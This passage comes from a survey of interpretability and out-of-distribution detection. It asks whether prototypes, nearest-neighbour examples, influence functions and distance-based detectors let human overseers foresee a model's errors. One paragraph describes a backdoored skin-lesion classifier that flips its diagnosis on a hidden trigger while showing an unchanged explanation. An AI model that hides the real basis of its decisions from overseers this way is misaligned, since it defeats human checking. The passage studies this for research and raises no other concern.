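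Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, found a milder version without tampering with anything. They trained TesNet, a relative of ProtoPNet, to sort photographs into seven groups of cats, dogs and their wild relatives, with one prototype per group. It was right about 88% of the time, but its prototypes bore very little resemblance to the image regions it matched them with. To be classified correctly, a photograph only has to be closer to the right prototype than to the other six. The match doesn't have to be close in absolute terms, although an overseer who reads "this looks like that" will suppose that it is.

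Baniecki and Biecek also showed that someone with control over training can hide the reason for a model's decision. They trained a skin-lesion classifier to change its answer from benign to malignant whenever a small trigger appeared in the picture. In a simple version of the attack, one of the prototypes highlighted the trigger, so a careful overseer could have caught it. In a more elaborate version, the classifier changed its answer but gave the same explanation as it would have for the picture without the trigger. An overseer who checked that explanation would have attributed the diagnosis to the lesion.

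### The patch on display

An overseer of a part-prototype network sees a box drawn around part of the photograph, not the embeddings. Chen and colleagues make this box by enlarging the 7 by 7 map of similarities to the size of the photograph, selecting the 5% of pixels with the highest values (about 2,500 of 50,176) and drawing the smallest rectangle that encloses them. If half of those pixels are on the reeds to the left of a bird and half are on the water to its right, the rectangle also encloses the bird, even though the bird had nothing to do with the match.

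Davoodi and colleagues show a real prototype with this fault. The similarity map highlighted the background, while the rectangle included the subject of the photograph. An overseer would have thought the network was relying on the subject and expected it to cope with a new background.

Enlarging the map can mislead even when the high values are all in one place, because each of the 49 positions reflects more than the square of pixels beneath it. The layers of an image network combine information from a much wider area. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) recommends tracing the similarity score back through the layers to find which pixels contributed most. The companion paper *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) describes checking the result by deleting the highlighted pixels,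 recalculating the similarity at the same position and dividing the new score by the old one.

If the ratio of the score after erasing the highlighted pixels to the original score is close to 0, those pixels produced the match. If it is close to 1, the match came from elsewhere in the image. In Chen and colleagues' example of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.499 against a head prototype. If erasing the highlighted head lowered the score only to 6.2, the ratio would be 0.95, and the highlight would be on the wrong patch. An overseer could also make the opposite mistake if a box wrongly placed on a branch persuaded them that a sound network was relying on the scenery.

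### Whether people see the likeness

Audits like these show that a mismatch can occur, but measuring how often it occurs on ordinary photographs requires human judgments. HIVE had already collected ratings of how similar prototypes and patches looked, but Davoodi and colleagues objected to its method. Participants gave fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which different people may interpret differently. HIVE also judged prototypes by their species label, without evidence that participants could tell 200 species apart. It used the misleading rectangles, hid the similarity scores and sorted the prototypes by class, so participants did not see the evidence the way the network combines it.

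In their own experiments, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw two pairs of pictures at a time. Each pair showed a prototype and the region that a network had matched with it, outlined closely instead of boxed. The workers chose the pair whose marked regions showed the same thing, or answered "both" or "none". Over 1,984 comparisons covering birds, cars and animals, they accepted 43% of the matches made by TesNet, the best of the six part-prototype networks tested, and 40% of those made by ProtoPNet.

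People's judgement of a match seems to have been affected by the other pair they saw with it. People accepted 49% of ProtoPNet's matches when the other pair came from TesNet but only 31% when it came from ACE, a method that groups image regions without classifying them. Even in the comparison with TesNet, they rejected about half of ProtoPNet's matches.

The same team then asked people to work out a network's answer from the ten best-matching prototypes for a photograph, their relative scores and each prototype's class number. For ProtoPNet, participants were right 96% of the time. This is consistent with the poor result on similarity, because they could find the answer without looking at the pictures, by checking which class number appeared most often and with the highest scores. The researchers had also kept only photographs for which those ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's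 decision. The result shows that people can follow how ProtoPNet adds up its scores, but an overseer who has to anticipate an answer does not have those scores yet.

Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DisParQ*, came closer to testing anticipation. Their method divides a photograph into regions and assigns each to one of 1,024 learned visual concepts, with at most 16 concepts per photograph. It uses the embedding of an existing image network and no class labels. The team asked 120 participants to rate from 1 to 5 how consistently each concept picked out the same part of an object, and then to choose which of four regions in a new photograph belonged to that concept. Participants rated the DisParQ concepts as significantly more consistent than those of two other methods. They chose the right region 69% of the time with DisParQ, compared with 60% and 53% with the other methods and 25%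 for guessing.

The participants could therefore extend what they had learned from examples to a photograph they hadn't seen, although they got almost a third of the regions wrong. They were predicting where a concept would appear, which is easier than predicting whether a classifier that uses the concept will make a mistake. Pardyl and colleagues caution that visually coherent concepts may encode spurious correlations. For example, a concept that always picks out water would be consistent and easy to recognise, but would still cause a bird classifier to misidentify birds photographed on dry land.

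### More capable networks are not easier to read

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested whether better networks see the world more as people do, using six image networks and 377 participants. Two had learned from labelled photographs. The other four (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) were foundation models, general-purpose networks that developers adapt to many tasks.

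The researchers broke each network's embedding down into thousands of features. For each feature they tested, participants saw nine photographs that activated it strongly, maps of where it was active in each, and a synthetic image designed to activate it. In one experiment, participants clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. In the other, they described the feature in words. On the clicking task, where chance is 50 and a perfect score is 100, the larger of the two label-trained networks scored 86. The foundation models of the same size scored between 71 and 80.

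These scores had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy at classifying photographs or with performance on two other visual tasks. But with only six networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in either direction to be significant by the usual test, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The strongest correlation, −0.77, suggested that networks better at dividing a scene into objects had features that were harder to describe. The data don't support the hope that more capable networks will be more interpretable, but six networks are too few to show that capability and interpretability are unrelated.

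Features were easier to interpret when they were confined to small regions of a photograph, with a correlation of 0.91 on the clicking task. They were also easier to interpret in networks that agreed with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. That correlation was 0.84 with one collection of human judgements and 0.71 with another, though the second was not statistically significant. Agreement about fine distinctions, such as those between two species of butterfly, made no clear difference.

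For an overseer, the most worrying result from Colin and colleagues may be that DINOv2 received the highest confidence ratings of the six networks but the lowest score on the clicking task. Participants gave the ratings after describing a feature. They still located DINOv2's features much better than chance.

### Training similarity towards human judgement

If the network's similarity is the problem, a designer can try to train it to match people's. A common method uses triplets. A person sees a picture x and says that picture a is more like it than picture b. The training then adds a penalty of

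max(0, d(x, a) − d(x, b) + m),

where d is the distance in the embedding and m is a safety margin. If the network puts a at a distance of 0.9, b at 0.7 and the margin is 0.2, the penalty is 0.4. It disappears once a is closer than b by at least the margin. In 2023 Han Liu and colleagues combined judgements of this kind with ordinary training on labels. People who saw neighbours from the resulting embedding found them more similar to the case in hand and made more accurate decisions with their help.

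If the classifier uses the new embedding, which reflects what people find similar, the neighbours are still evidence about how the classifier works. It is in effect a different classifier, though, and may be more or less accurate than the old one. If the designer keeps the old classifier and uses the new embedding only to choose which pictures to show, the pictures reflect what people find similar and are not evidence about how the classifier works.

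A search by human similarity would match the cow on sand with the cow on grass instead of the camel on sand. The overseer would find the comparison convincing and expect the model to answer "cow", without seeing the one picture that could have exposed the problem.

*Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by changing the classifier along with its examples. Its method, YoursProtoP, splits prototypes that mix two things, such as a bird's head and wing. A user sorts the image patches that activate the prototype into group A, group B or neither. The program then copies the prototype and trains one copy on each group, so that the classifier itself makes the distinction the user asked for.

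In a study, 54 participants judged that 80% to 88% of the prototypes they had split were more consistent afterwards, depending on whether the photographs showed pets, cars or birds. They were rating the results of their own sorting, which may have made them generous. An objective measure also improved. On the bird photographs, the share of a prototype's patches that showed its most common body part rose from 84% to 90%, and the classifier was as accurate as before.

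That was after splitting ten prototypes. Michalski and colleagues could make many more splits on artificial pictures of birds, where accuracy fell as the number of splits grew. For the pets, users agreed on how to sort the patches only about half the time, so there may be no single human standard of similarity to train towards.

Kim and Ha (2026), in *Engram Memory Network*, found a similar trade-off in a network that retrieves whole training images as prototypes. Settings that raised its accuracy, to as much as 97.4% on one standard set of photographs, also made its prototypes less similar to the input. Kim and Ha chose a less accurate default to get better explanations. They measured similarity with automatic formulas, so it is still unclear whether people would notice the difference.

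There is also a limit to what any distance can capture. The distance from x to y is the same as the distance from y to x, but human judgements of similarity are not always symmetrical. Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning (2025), in *Tversky Neural Networks*, recall the psychologist Amos Tversky's example: people say that a son resembles his father, not that the father resembles his son. Tversky proposed in 1977 that people compare sets of features:

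S(a, b) = θ·f(A and B) − α·f(A only) − β·f(B only),

where f measures how prominent the features are and θ, α and β are weights. Suppose that a young bird has four noticeable features and an adult has eight, that they share three, and that every feature counts equally. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of the young bird to the adult is 3 − 0.8 − 1.0 = 1.2, while the similarity of the adult to the young bird is 3 − 4.0 − 0.2 = −1.2.

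Doumbouya and colleagues built this formula into the last layer of an image network. With the rest of the network frozen, accuracy on a collection of North American bird images rose from 36.0% to 44.9%. The layer can express asymmetrical judgements, but it learned its features and weights from species labels, so it could still rely on the sky behind a bird.

### Training passages behind a language model's answer

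For a language model, the stored cases are passages of its training text. A developer can search for the passages that affected an answer or for those that resemble it, and the two searches may return quite different passages.

Influence functions estimate effect. They ask how much more probable an answer would become if one training passage had counted slightly more during training. To a first approximation,

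influence = g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(passage),

where each g lists how the log-probability of the text changes with each of the model's parameters, and H describes how sharply the training loss curves around the final parameters. A passage scores highly if the adjustments that would make it more probable would also make the answer more probable. Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method in 2023 to models with up to 52 billion parameters, using an approximation because H is far too large to calculate. In the smaller models, the most influential passages often shared words with the answer. In the largest, they were more often related to it in theme.

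OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the complete training text of the institute's OLMo models for long word-for-word matches with a model's answer and displays the documents that contain them. A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that they led the model to produce the answer.

A passage that repeats an answer word for word can have much less influence on it than a paraphrase. Suppose a model has only two parameters, H leaves the numbers unchanged, and g for the answer is (1, 0). One passage contains the exact answer, but the model already predicts that passage almost perfectly, so its g is close to zero, say (0.01, 0). Another passage makes the same point in different words, which the model predicts less well, and its g is (0.5, 0.3). Their influences are 0.01 and 0.5. A search for matching words would return the first passage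 and miss the second.

Repetition in the training data also makes it hard to identify which text caused an answer. Thousands of web pages state that Canberra is the capital of Australia. If a developer deleted any one of them and retrained the model, it would still answer "Canberra", so no single page caused the answer, even though all of them together probably did. A model can also compose a common phrase from other material and match a page by coincidence. Retraining without the suspected passages would show whether they caused the answer, but retraining a large model is too expensive to do routinely.

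Even if a search perfectly identified the passages that caused a model's answer, people might not be able to use them to predict its other answers. An overseer who traces an answer to a reliable encyclopaedia has good reason to believe it, but can't infer that the model will give the same answer when someone rewords the question. To test whether such passages help, researchers could show participants a question, the model's answer and the most influential passages, and ask them to predict the model's answer to a reworded question. A second group would read passages chosen for matching words, and a third would read none.

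## Whether distance to the nearest example warns of unfamiliar inputs

The bird classifier's search returns five photographs of birds even for a picture of a bicycle, because a nearest neighbour always exists. Anyone would notice the bicycle, but few people would notice that a gull belonged to none of the classifier's 200 species, and five photographs of similar gulls would make the wrong label look plausible.

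The program ranks the pictures by distance, but an explanation that shows only the pictures leaves the distances out. Suppose that a familiar tern's neighbours are 0.20 to 0.25 away in the embedding, and the strange gull's are 0.80 to 0.85 away. Both displays would look alike, with one label above five birds. Researchers have built several detectors that use such distances to warn of unfamiliar inputs.

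### How far away the neighbours are

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, proposed a simple rule. The program scales every embedding to length 1, measures the distance from the new input to each training case, and takes the k-th smallest distance, r_k. It flags the input as unfamiliar if

r_k > t.

The designer sets the threshold t using only familiar data. As *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes, the designer calculates r_k for n familiar cases, sorts the distances from smallest to largest and takes the one in position n(1 − α), where α is the share of familiar inputs the designer is willing to flag by mistake. With 1,000 cases and α = 5%, t is the 950th smallest distance.

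After the scaling, the distance between two embeddings depends only on the angle θ between them and equals √(2 − 2cos θ). A cosine of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.2, and a cosine of 0.5 gives a distance of 1. Without the scaling, the method hardly works, because familiar images tend to have longer embeddings, so two of them can be far apart even when they point in nearly the same direction. When Sun and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, about 38% of unfamiliar images passed as familiar with the scaling and about 99% without it.

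Measuring the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour instead of the first stops a single odd training picture from making a strange input look familiar. The team set k to 1,000 for ImageNet. Searching a random 1% of the training pictures with k = 10 worked almost as well.

The standard measure of such a detector is the share of unfamiliar inputs it accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the average was 29%. It fell to 11% with contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together in the embedding. For ImageNet, the averages were 55% and 38%. The share also varied widely between collections of unfamiliar images. With the ordinary ImageNet network, the detector accepted only 11% of pictures of textures but 78% of pictures from a collection of places.

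### Whether the neighbours agree

Agreement among the neighbours becomes evidence if the program searches every class instead of only the predicted one. Papernot and McDaniel (2018) built a detector on this idea in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* and searched for neighbours at every layer of the network, since each layer produces its own intermediate embedding.

At each layer, the method finds the 75 nearest training cases. For each possible label j, it then counts the neighbours that disagree:

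α(x, j) = the number of neighbours, over all layers, whose label is not j.

To judge whether a count is high, the method compares it with the counts that several hundred held-out cases have for their true labels. The support for label j is the share of held-out cases whose count is at least α(x, j). The method predicts the label with the most support, and that support is the prediction's credibility.

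Suppose a network for reading digits has four layers, which gives 300 neighbours for each input, and 750 digits are held out. A new handwritten 3 has 40 neighbours with some other label. If 300 of the held-out digits have at least 40 disagreeing neighbours, the credibility is 40%. For a letter B, the best available label might be 8, with 190 neighbours disagreeing. If only 15 held-out digits have at least that many, the credibility is 2%.

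In Papernot and McDaniel's experiments, a network for handwritten digits gave its answers for printed letters an average probability of 33%, but their average credibility was 6%. For digits rotated by 45 degrees, the figures were 31% and 9%. A network for house numbers gave its answers for pictures of animals and objects an average probability of 52%, but their average credibility was 15%. The method left accuracy on ordinary test images almost unchanged. However, the averages don't show how many unfamiliar inputs a credibility cut-off would catch, and many ordinary house numbers also had low credibility.

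The count does not depend on distance, so an input that is far from every example will still have high credibility if its nearest neighbours all have the same label. A bird on the boundary between two tern species could instead have very close neighbours with different labels. A designer who wants to catch both cases needs both the count and the distance.

### Prototype networks that decline to answer

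ProtoPNet converts its similarity scores into probabilities, which add up to 100% even when no prototype matches well. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *PIP-Net*, show how this conversion can inflate weak evidence: class scores of 0.12, 0.65 and 0.21 become 26%, 45% and 29%. Their own part-prototype network, PIP-Net, leaves out the conversion when it classifies a new image. Each prototype gets a presence score p between 0 and 1, and the score for a class is

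score = Σ p × w,

where w is the prototype's weight for that class and is never negative. If the relevant prototypes are absent, every class scores close to zero, and the network can decline to answer.

Suppose that two prototypes for a breed of cat have weights of 5 and 4. A photograph with presence scores of 0.9 and 0.8 for these prototypes scores 7.7 for that breed. A lorry with presence scores of 0.01 and 0.02 scores 0.13. The network does not classify an image when its score is below a threshold for the class. Nauta and colleagues set this threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass.

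With those thresholds, a network trained on cats and dogs accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs. One trained on birds accepted 1.1% of cars and 8.1% of pets, and one trained on cars accepted 5.6% of pets and 7.8% of birds. These results are good, but the test was easy, because a person can tell a car from a cat without a warning. The experiment didn't include unknown species of bird.

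PIP-Net's design could also lead it to classify an unfamiliar photograph when it should decline. It divides each patch of a photograph among its prototypes in shares that add up to 1, even when the patch is unlike anything in the training data. The model can still decline if those shares are spread thinly or fall on prototypes that carry no weight for any class, but it may fail to do so if a large share goes to a prototype that does carry weight.

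Hase, Chen and colleagues (2019) set a harder test in *Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes*. They trained a network on 15 classes grouped under broader ones. The three vehicle classes were ambulances, pickups and sports cars. They then tested the network on images of forklifts, taxis, tractors and mountain bikes. The aim was for it to label a forklift as a new kind of vehicle.

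The prototypes recognised the vehicle, but Hase and colleagues trained a separate classifier to detect that it was new. They trained it on the network's class scores, using three of the new vehicles as examples of novelty, and tested it on the fourth. Across all the broad classes, such detectors were right about 74% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 52% for a threshold on the network's highest probability. The better detectors needed examples of unfamiliar things in advance, which a designer may not have.

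*Understanding the Extra Ordinary* (2024) describes a way to add a similar check to a trained network. The method compares the concepts the network used for an image with the typical pattern for the class, and treats a large deviation as a sign of an outlier.

### How well detectors work now

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, compared 18 detectors on ImageNet networks. They separated "far" inputs, which have little in common with the training classes, from "near" ones, which resemble those classes in appearance and meaning. For the k-th-neighbour rule on the three main networks, the results were:

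| Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC | Share that passed as familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Far | 89% to 91% | 32% to 35% |
| Near | 69% to 74% | 71% to 74% |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. Shin and Kim attribute the gap to far inputs activating few of the features typical of their predicted class, while near inputs activate them almost as real members of the class would.

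Their remedy adds to an existing detector's score a measure of how unusual the new input is for its predicted class. The measure uses the 16 directions in the embedding along which that class's members are most active, and allows for how much members normally vary along them. This improved the AUROC for near inputs in all 126 combinations of 18 detectors and seven networks, but the best combination on each of the three main networks still had an AUROC of only 81% to 82% and missed 61% to 63% of near inputs.

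The line between near and far is partly a matter of judgement. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) instead draws it using distances in the embedding space of the foundation model CLIP. This makes the division repeatable, but inputs that are close together in CLIP's embedding may not be close together in that of the classifier under test. Unfamiliar inputs may be easier to detect in text. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a simple detector based on the angle between embeddings is highly effective with the LLaMA family of language models.

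The number of false alarms also matters to an overseer. Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 familiar photographs and 100 near but unfamiliar ones, and the neighbour rule misses 72% of the unfamiliar ones. The rule would raise 50 false alarms and 28 correct ones. If the 100 unfamiliar photographs were far inputs instead, it would catch about 66 of them.

These experiments tested algorithms, and no person read the warnings, so they don't show whether an overseer would act on the 28 correct alarms or stop paying attention because of the 50 false ones. A raw distance of 0.8 would mean little to most people. "Farther than 99% of familiar photographs" is easier to understand, but a designer would still have to test whether it changed anyone's decisions.

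### Differences that the embedding discards

A distance detector can measure only differences that the embedding preserves. Suppose every input has two coordinates and the network keeps only the first, so that h(x₁, x₂) = x₁. The training point (1, 0) and a new input (1, 100) are 100 units apart, but both are mapped to 1, so the distance between their embeddings is zero. A nearest-neighbour detector will therefore treat the new input as familiar, whatever the threshold.

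This is an extreme case of feature collapse, in which a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same parts of the embedding as familiar ones. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) traces the idea to van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020) and gives it as one reason distance can fail to reveal gaps in what a network has learned.

Ordinary training can encourage feature collapse. If the second coordinate never helps to predict a label, the network loses no accuracy by discarding it. Training also tends to shrink the differences between members of a class, a process called neural collapse, which *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) links directly to feature collapse. Good test results don't rule out feature collapse. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) shows this on a toy problem with two crescent-shaped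 classes, where networks with the same test performance differed in whether their features had collapsed.

One group of remedies requires distances in the embedding to stay roughly in proportion to distances between inputs:

L₁·d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂·d(x, x′).

*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) explains that the lower limit keeps distinct inputs from having nearly the same embedding, and the upper limit keeps meaningless pixel changes from moving the embedding too far. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 100) are 100 apart, so with L₁ = 0.1 their embeddings must be at least 10 apart. The embedding (x₁, 0.1x₂) meets this requirement, and a detector could then flag the new input.

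A designer can enforce such limits by building the network from layers that output x + g(x), where x is the layer's input, and capping how much g can stretch distances. If g multiplies any distance by at most c, and c is less than 1, the layer multiplies it by between 1 − c and 1 + c. The guarantee weakens with each added layer. With c = 0.5 and ten layers, the lower limit is 0.5¹⁰, about a thousandth of the original distance.

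The evidence for these remedies is mixed. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) reports that they reduced collapse, mostly because of the step that adds the input back. Training the network to reconstruct its inputs, another proposed remedy, did not prevent collapse. Keeping every feature also had a drawback, since a digit classifier made to retain colour, which was irrelevant to its task, performed worse on unfamiliar coloured digits. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) argues that the small limits designers usually aim for can draw embeddings towards their average and make collapse worse.

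Developers also have to choose which distance between inputs to preserve. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) calls for embeddings that reflect differences in meaning, but differences between pixels are much easier to calculate. Moving a tern slightly to the left in an image changes many pixels but not the species, whereas changing the colour of its bill alters very few pixels but may be what separates it from another species.

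### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Even a perfect novelty detector would not reliably predict errors, because a network can label some unfamiliar inputs correctly. If the second coordinate of (1, 100) records the brightness of a photograph, the network may be right to ignore it and will probably give the correct label, but if it records something that separates two species, the network may give the wrong label.

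The reverse can also happen. An accurate novelty detector would not have flagged the elegant tern, because the species was in the training data. The cow on sand might also go unflagged. Although the training data included no cows on sand, this one was only 0.2 from the stored camel in the model's measure, with the weights in the earlier example.

Hase and colleagues' network put 62% of images from unknown classes in the right broad class, where guessing would have achieved about 17%. It correctly called one unfamiliar object, a forklift, a vehicle, with a wheel as the strongest evidence. It wrongly called another, a revolver, an everyday object with a probability of 99%.

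In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) trained a model to tell code functions with a security flaw from repaired versions of the same functions. To measure how closely error is related to distance, they sorted 1,690 test functions into ten equal groups by distance to the nearest training example. Accuracy was 83% in the nearest group and 48%, about what guessing would achieve, in the farthest.

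Despite this large drop, distance was a poor guide to individual errors. About 28 of the 169 answers in the nearest group were wrong, and about 81 of the 169 in the farthest group were right. A randomly chosen wrong answer was farther from the training data than a randomly chosen right one only 59% of the time. The same kind of measure was better at recognising unfamiliar code, with an average AUROC of 74%. These figures may slightly overstate how well distance works, because the team used the layer and number of neighbours that worked best in its own comparison.

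The model was less accurate on some code that was closer to its training examples. Functions with flaws disclosed in 2024, later than the training examples, were the most distant, at an average of 0.71, and the model classified 57% of them correctly. Functions from software projects missing from the training data were closer, at about 0.65, but the model classified only 52% correctly. Accuracy also varied by type of flaw. Code that wrote outside its allotted memory and code that used memory after releasing it were almost equally far from the training data, at 0.55 and 0.57, but the model classified 72% of the out-of-bounds writes correctly and only 54% of the uses after release.

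Ievtushenko and colleagues also found that the model was more likely to call a repaired function flawed when it lay closer to flawed training examples than to repaired ones. The rate of these false alarms rose from 9% in the tenth of repaired functions that were relatively closest to repaired examples to 59% in the tenth relatively closest to flawed ones. But an overseer would struggle to see this in a list of neighbours, because an average of 5.1 of the ten nearest examples were flawed when the model raised a false alarm, compared with 4.6 when it correctly recognised the repair.

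## Experiments in which people predict the model's answer

An overseer can also guess what the model will do from the neighbours alone, without a detector. Glasgow and colleagues tested this with the classifier that sorts photographs into baseball and other subjects. People who saw neighbours predicted its answers better than people who didn't, but they scored only slightly higher than they would have by assuming it was always right.

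### Four neighbours and a baseball classifier

The experiment had 149 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each saw 60 photographs in three blocks of 20, half of them about baseball. For each photograph, participants first said whether they thought it was about baseball, then predicted whether the classifier would label it that way. Afterwards they saw the actual classification. A control group saw only the photograph in all three blocks. In the second and third blocks, the other participants also saw the photograph's four nearest neighbours in a row beneath it.

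| Correct predictions out of 20 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Group with neighbours from block 2 | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |
| Always-correct baseline | 14 | 14 | 14 |

The gap of 1.5 photographs in the last block is too large to put down to chance. To see how it relates to failure, start from the always-correct baseline. A participant gains a point on it for each error they predict and loses one for each right answer they doubt:

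score = 14 + errors predicted − right answers doubted.

The control group's score of 12.8 means that, on average, people doubted 1.2 more right answers than the number of errors they correctly predicted. With neighbours, people correctly predicted more errors than the number of right answers they doubted, by an average of 0.3. Glasgow and colleagues report only total scores, so these people may have predicted one of the six errors or five of them.

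Participants predicted the classifier's answer more accurately when more of the neighbours matched it, as would be expected if they mostly counted how many of the four neighbours showed baseball and went with the majority. The researchers had deliberately picked photographs whose neighbours often belonged to the other class, so this shortcut would have produced many predictions of failure, some of them right.

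The classifier's first stage turns a photograph into 4,096 numbers, and its second stage, a large set of decision trees that vote, sorts photographs using those numbers. To find a photograph's neighbours, the researchers compressed the 4,096 numbers to two with t-SNE, a method for drawing flat maps of complicated data, and took the four closest pictures on the map, which the decision trees never used. Two photographs can be next to each other on the map but farther apart when compared on all 4,096 numbers, so the experiment may underestimate how informative neighbours chosen using all the numbers would be to people.

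It is also unclear what participants learned. Some of those who did well seem to have formed a useful idea of the classifier. One wrote that the field and the players' uniforms had turned out to matter more than bats and gloves. Another participant reported that only their confusion had changed. In the last two blocks, the group given neighbours could see them during every prediction, so the neighbours may have helped with each photograph without teaching anything general. A fourth block with the neighbours removed would have shown whether people could still predict the classifier's answers.

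### When examples change what people see

The neighbours also made people worse at labelling the photographs themselves, which the researchers had not expected. In the first block, before seeing any neighbours, the experimental group labelled 98.9% of the photographs correctly. With neighbours on the screen, this fell to 92.4% in the second block and 93.4% in the third, while the control group stayed at about 98%. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people had begun to see the pictures as the machine did.

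A person can correctly predict a model's wrong answer by making the same mistake, without foreseeing that the model will fail. For example, if the classifier labels a baseball photograph as football and the four neighbours show football, a participant who also thinks the photograph shows football will get credit for predicting the classifier's answer. In the last block, participants who saw neighbours mislabelled about 1.3 of the 20 photographs, compared with about 0.4 in the control group. If the classifier also got all of those extra photographs wrong, shared mistakes would account for 0.9 of the 1.5 additional correct predictions.

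Examples can also distort people's own judgement of text. In *PROTOTEX*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022) built a model that decides whether a sentence from a news article contains propaganda. It compares the sentence's embedding with 20 learned prototypes and bases its answer entirely on the distances. The explanation shows the training sentence closest to each of the five prototypes that most influenced the answer.

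Participants judged whether 20 sentences contained propaganda. The model had judged ten correctly and ten incorrectly, and the researchers told participants that it was wrong half the time. Without examples, participants were right 59% of the time. With the model's examples, their accuracy depended on whether the model was right. On sentences the model had misjudged, they were right 38% of the time, or 26% if they also saw its answer. On sentences it had judged correctly, participants who saw both the examples and the answer were right 84% of the time. Showing participants five randomly chosen training sentences lowered accuracy to 44%, so some of the harm may come from reading irrelevant sentences.

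In a second task, participants saw the five training sentences and predicted the model's answer. They were right 50% of the time with the model's examples and 43.3% of the time with random ones. Participants could also answer "I have no idea", which they did 8% of the time with the model's examples and 23% of the time with random ones. Excluding those responses, 54% of the predictions were right with the model's examples and 56% with random ones. The model's examples made people more willing to make a prediction, but there is no sign that they made the predictions more accurate.

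Participants who saw the model's examples predicted 57% of its right answers and 43% of its wrong ones. Without the "no idea" responses, the figures are about 59% and 50%, so participants did no better than chance on the model's errors.

### How strongly people expect the model to agree with them

One likely reason people find errors harder to predict is belief projection. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, measured it and tested whether examples could reduce it. They told participants that a robot had learned to classify photographs but sometimes made mistakes. On each trial, participants saw a photograph and two categories, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and guessed which one the robot would choose. They received no feedback on their guesses. The robot was a version of ResNet-50 that had misclassified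 100 of the 150 photographs.

For a misclassified photograph, the two options were the true category and the robot's wrong answer, so someone who always expected the robot to be right would have scored 33%. The 76 people who saw no explanation predicted 85.3% of the robot's right answers and 32.5% of its errors.

Even that 32.5% may reflect little knowledge of the robot. A person who can't tell two breeds of terrier apart has to guess, and will pick the robot's wrong answer half the time. As a rough check, suppose people always chose the true category when they recognised the photograph and guessed otherwise. To produce these scores, they would have to recognise 71% of the photographs the robot got right and 35% of those it got wrong. These rates are plausible if photographs that confuse a network also tend to confuse people.

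The researchers also asked seven raters which pairs of categories they could tell apart. On the pairs the raters found familiar, participants were better at predicting the robot's right answers and worse at predicting its errors. This fits belief projection, in which people who are surer of an answer are also surer that the robot knows it. An expert overseer's confidence in their own answer could therefore make the model's mistakes harder to foresee.

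Bayesian Teaching, the method behind the explanations, treats the choice of examples as a teaching problem. It looks for the examples most likely to lead a learner to a particular conclusion, which in this case is the robot's answer, right or wrong. Each set contains two photographs from the category the robot chose and two from the alternative. The method gives the set a helpfulness score:

helpfulness = f(robot's category) / [f(robot's category) + f(alternative)],

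where f measures how well the new photograph fits with the two examples of that category. It is highest when the new photograph's embedding lies close to a point near the average of theirs.

The robot might, for example, call a photograph of a barn a flagpole. If the photograph's fit is 0.06 with a pair of flagpole pictures and 0.01 with a pair of barn pictures, the helpfulness of the four together is 0.06/0.07, or 0.86. Another four pictures with fits of 0.02 (flagpole) and 0.03 (barn) would score 0.40 and would point the learner towards "barn". The researchers counted a set as helpful if it scored above 0.8. For comparison, they also made "random" sets whose scores ranged evenly from 0 to 1, so some were misleading.

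This calculation uses the robot's own network as the imagined learner, so the method finds pictures that would lead that network to the robot's answer. The pictures may not lead a person to the same answer if the robot's mistake came from something people would ignore.

The 15 conditions varied whether participants saw the names of the categories or just "Category A" and "Category B", whether they saw helpful examples, random examples or none, and whether they saw heat maps in one of two styles or no heat maps. That would make 18 combinations, but the researchers dropped the three with neither names nor examples, where people could only have guessed. After the researchers excluded people who answered too fast, 631 participants remained.

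The full explanation consisted of category names, helpful examples and heat maps. The 66 people who received it in either style of heat map agreed with the robot more often than the group that saw only the photograph and the names:

| | No explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All answers predicted | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Errors predicted | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Right answers predicted | 85.3% | 78.9% |

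With the explanation, people predicted more of the model's errors but also predicted errors on more of its correct answers. Calculating d′ from these averages, and counting a guess at the false category as a prediction of failure, gives about 0.60 without the explanation and 0.65 with it. The explanation mainly made people more likely to predict a mistake and barely improved their ability to tell which answers would be mistakes.
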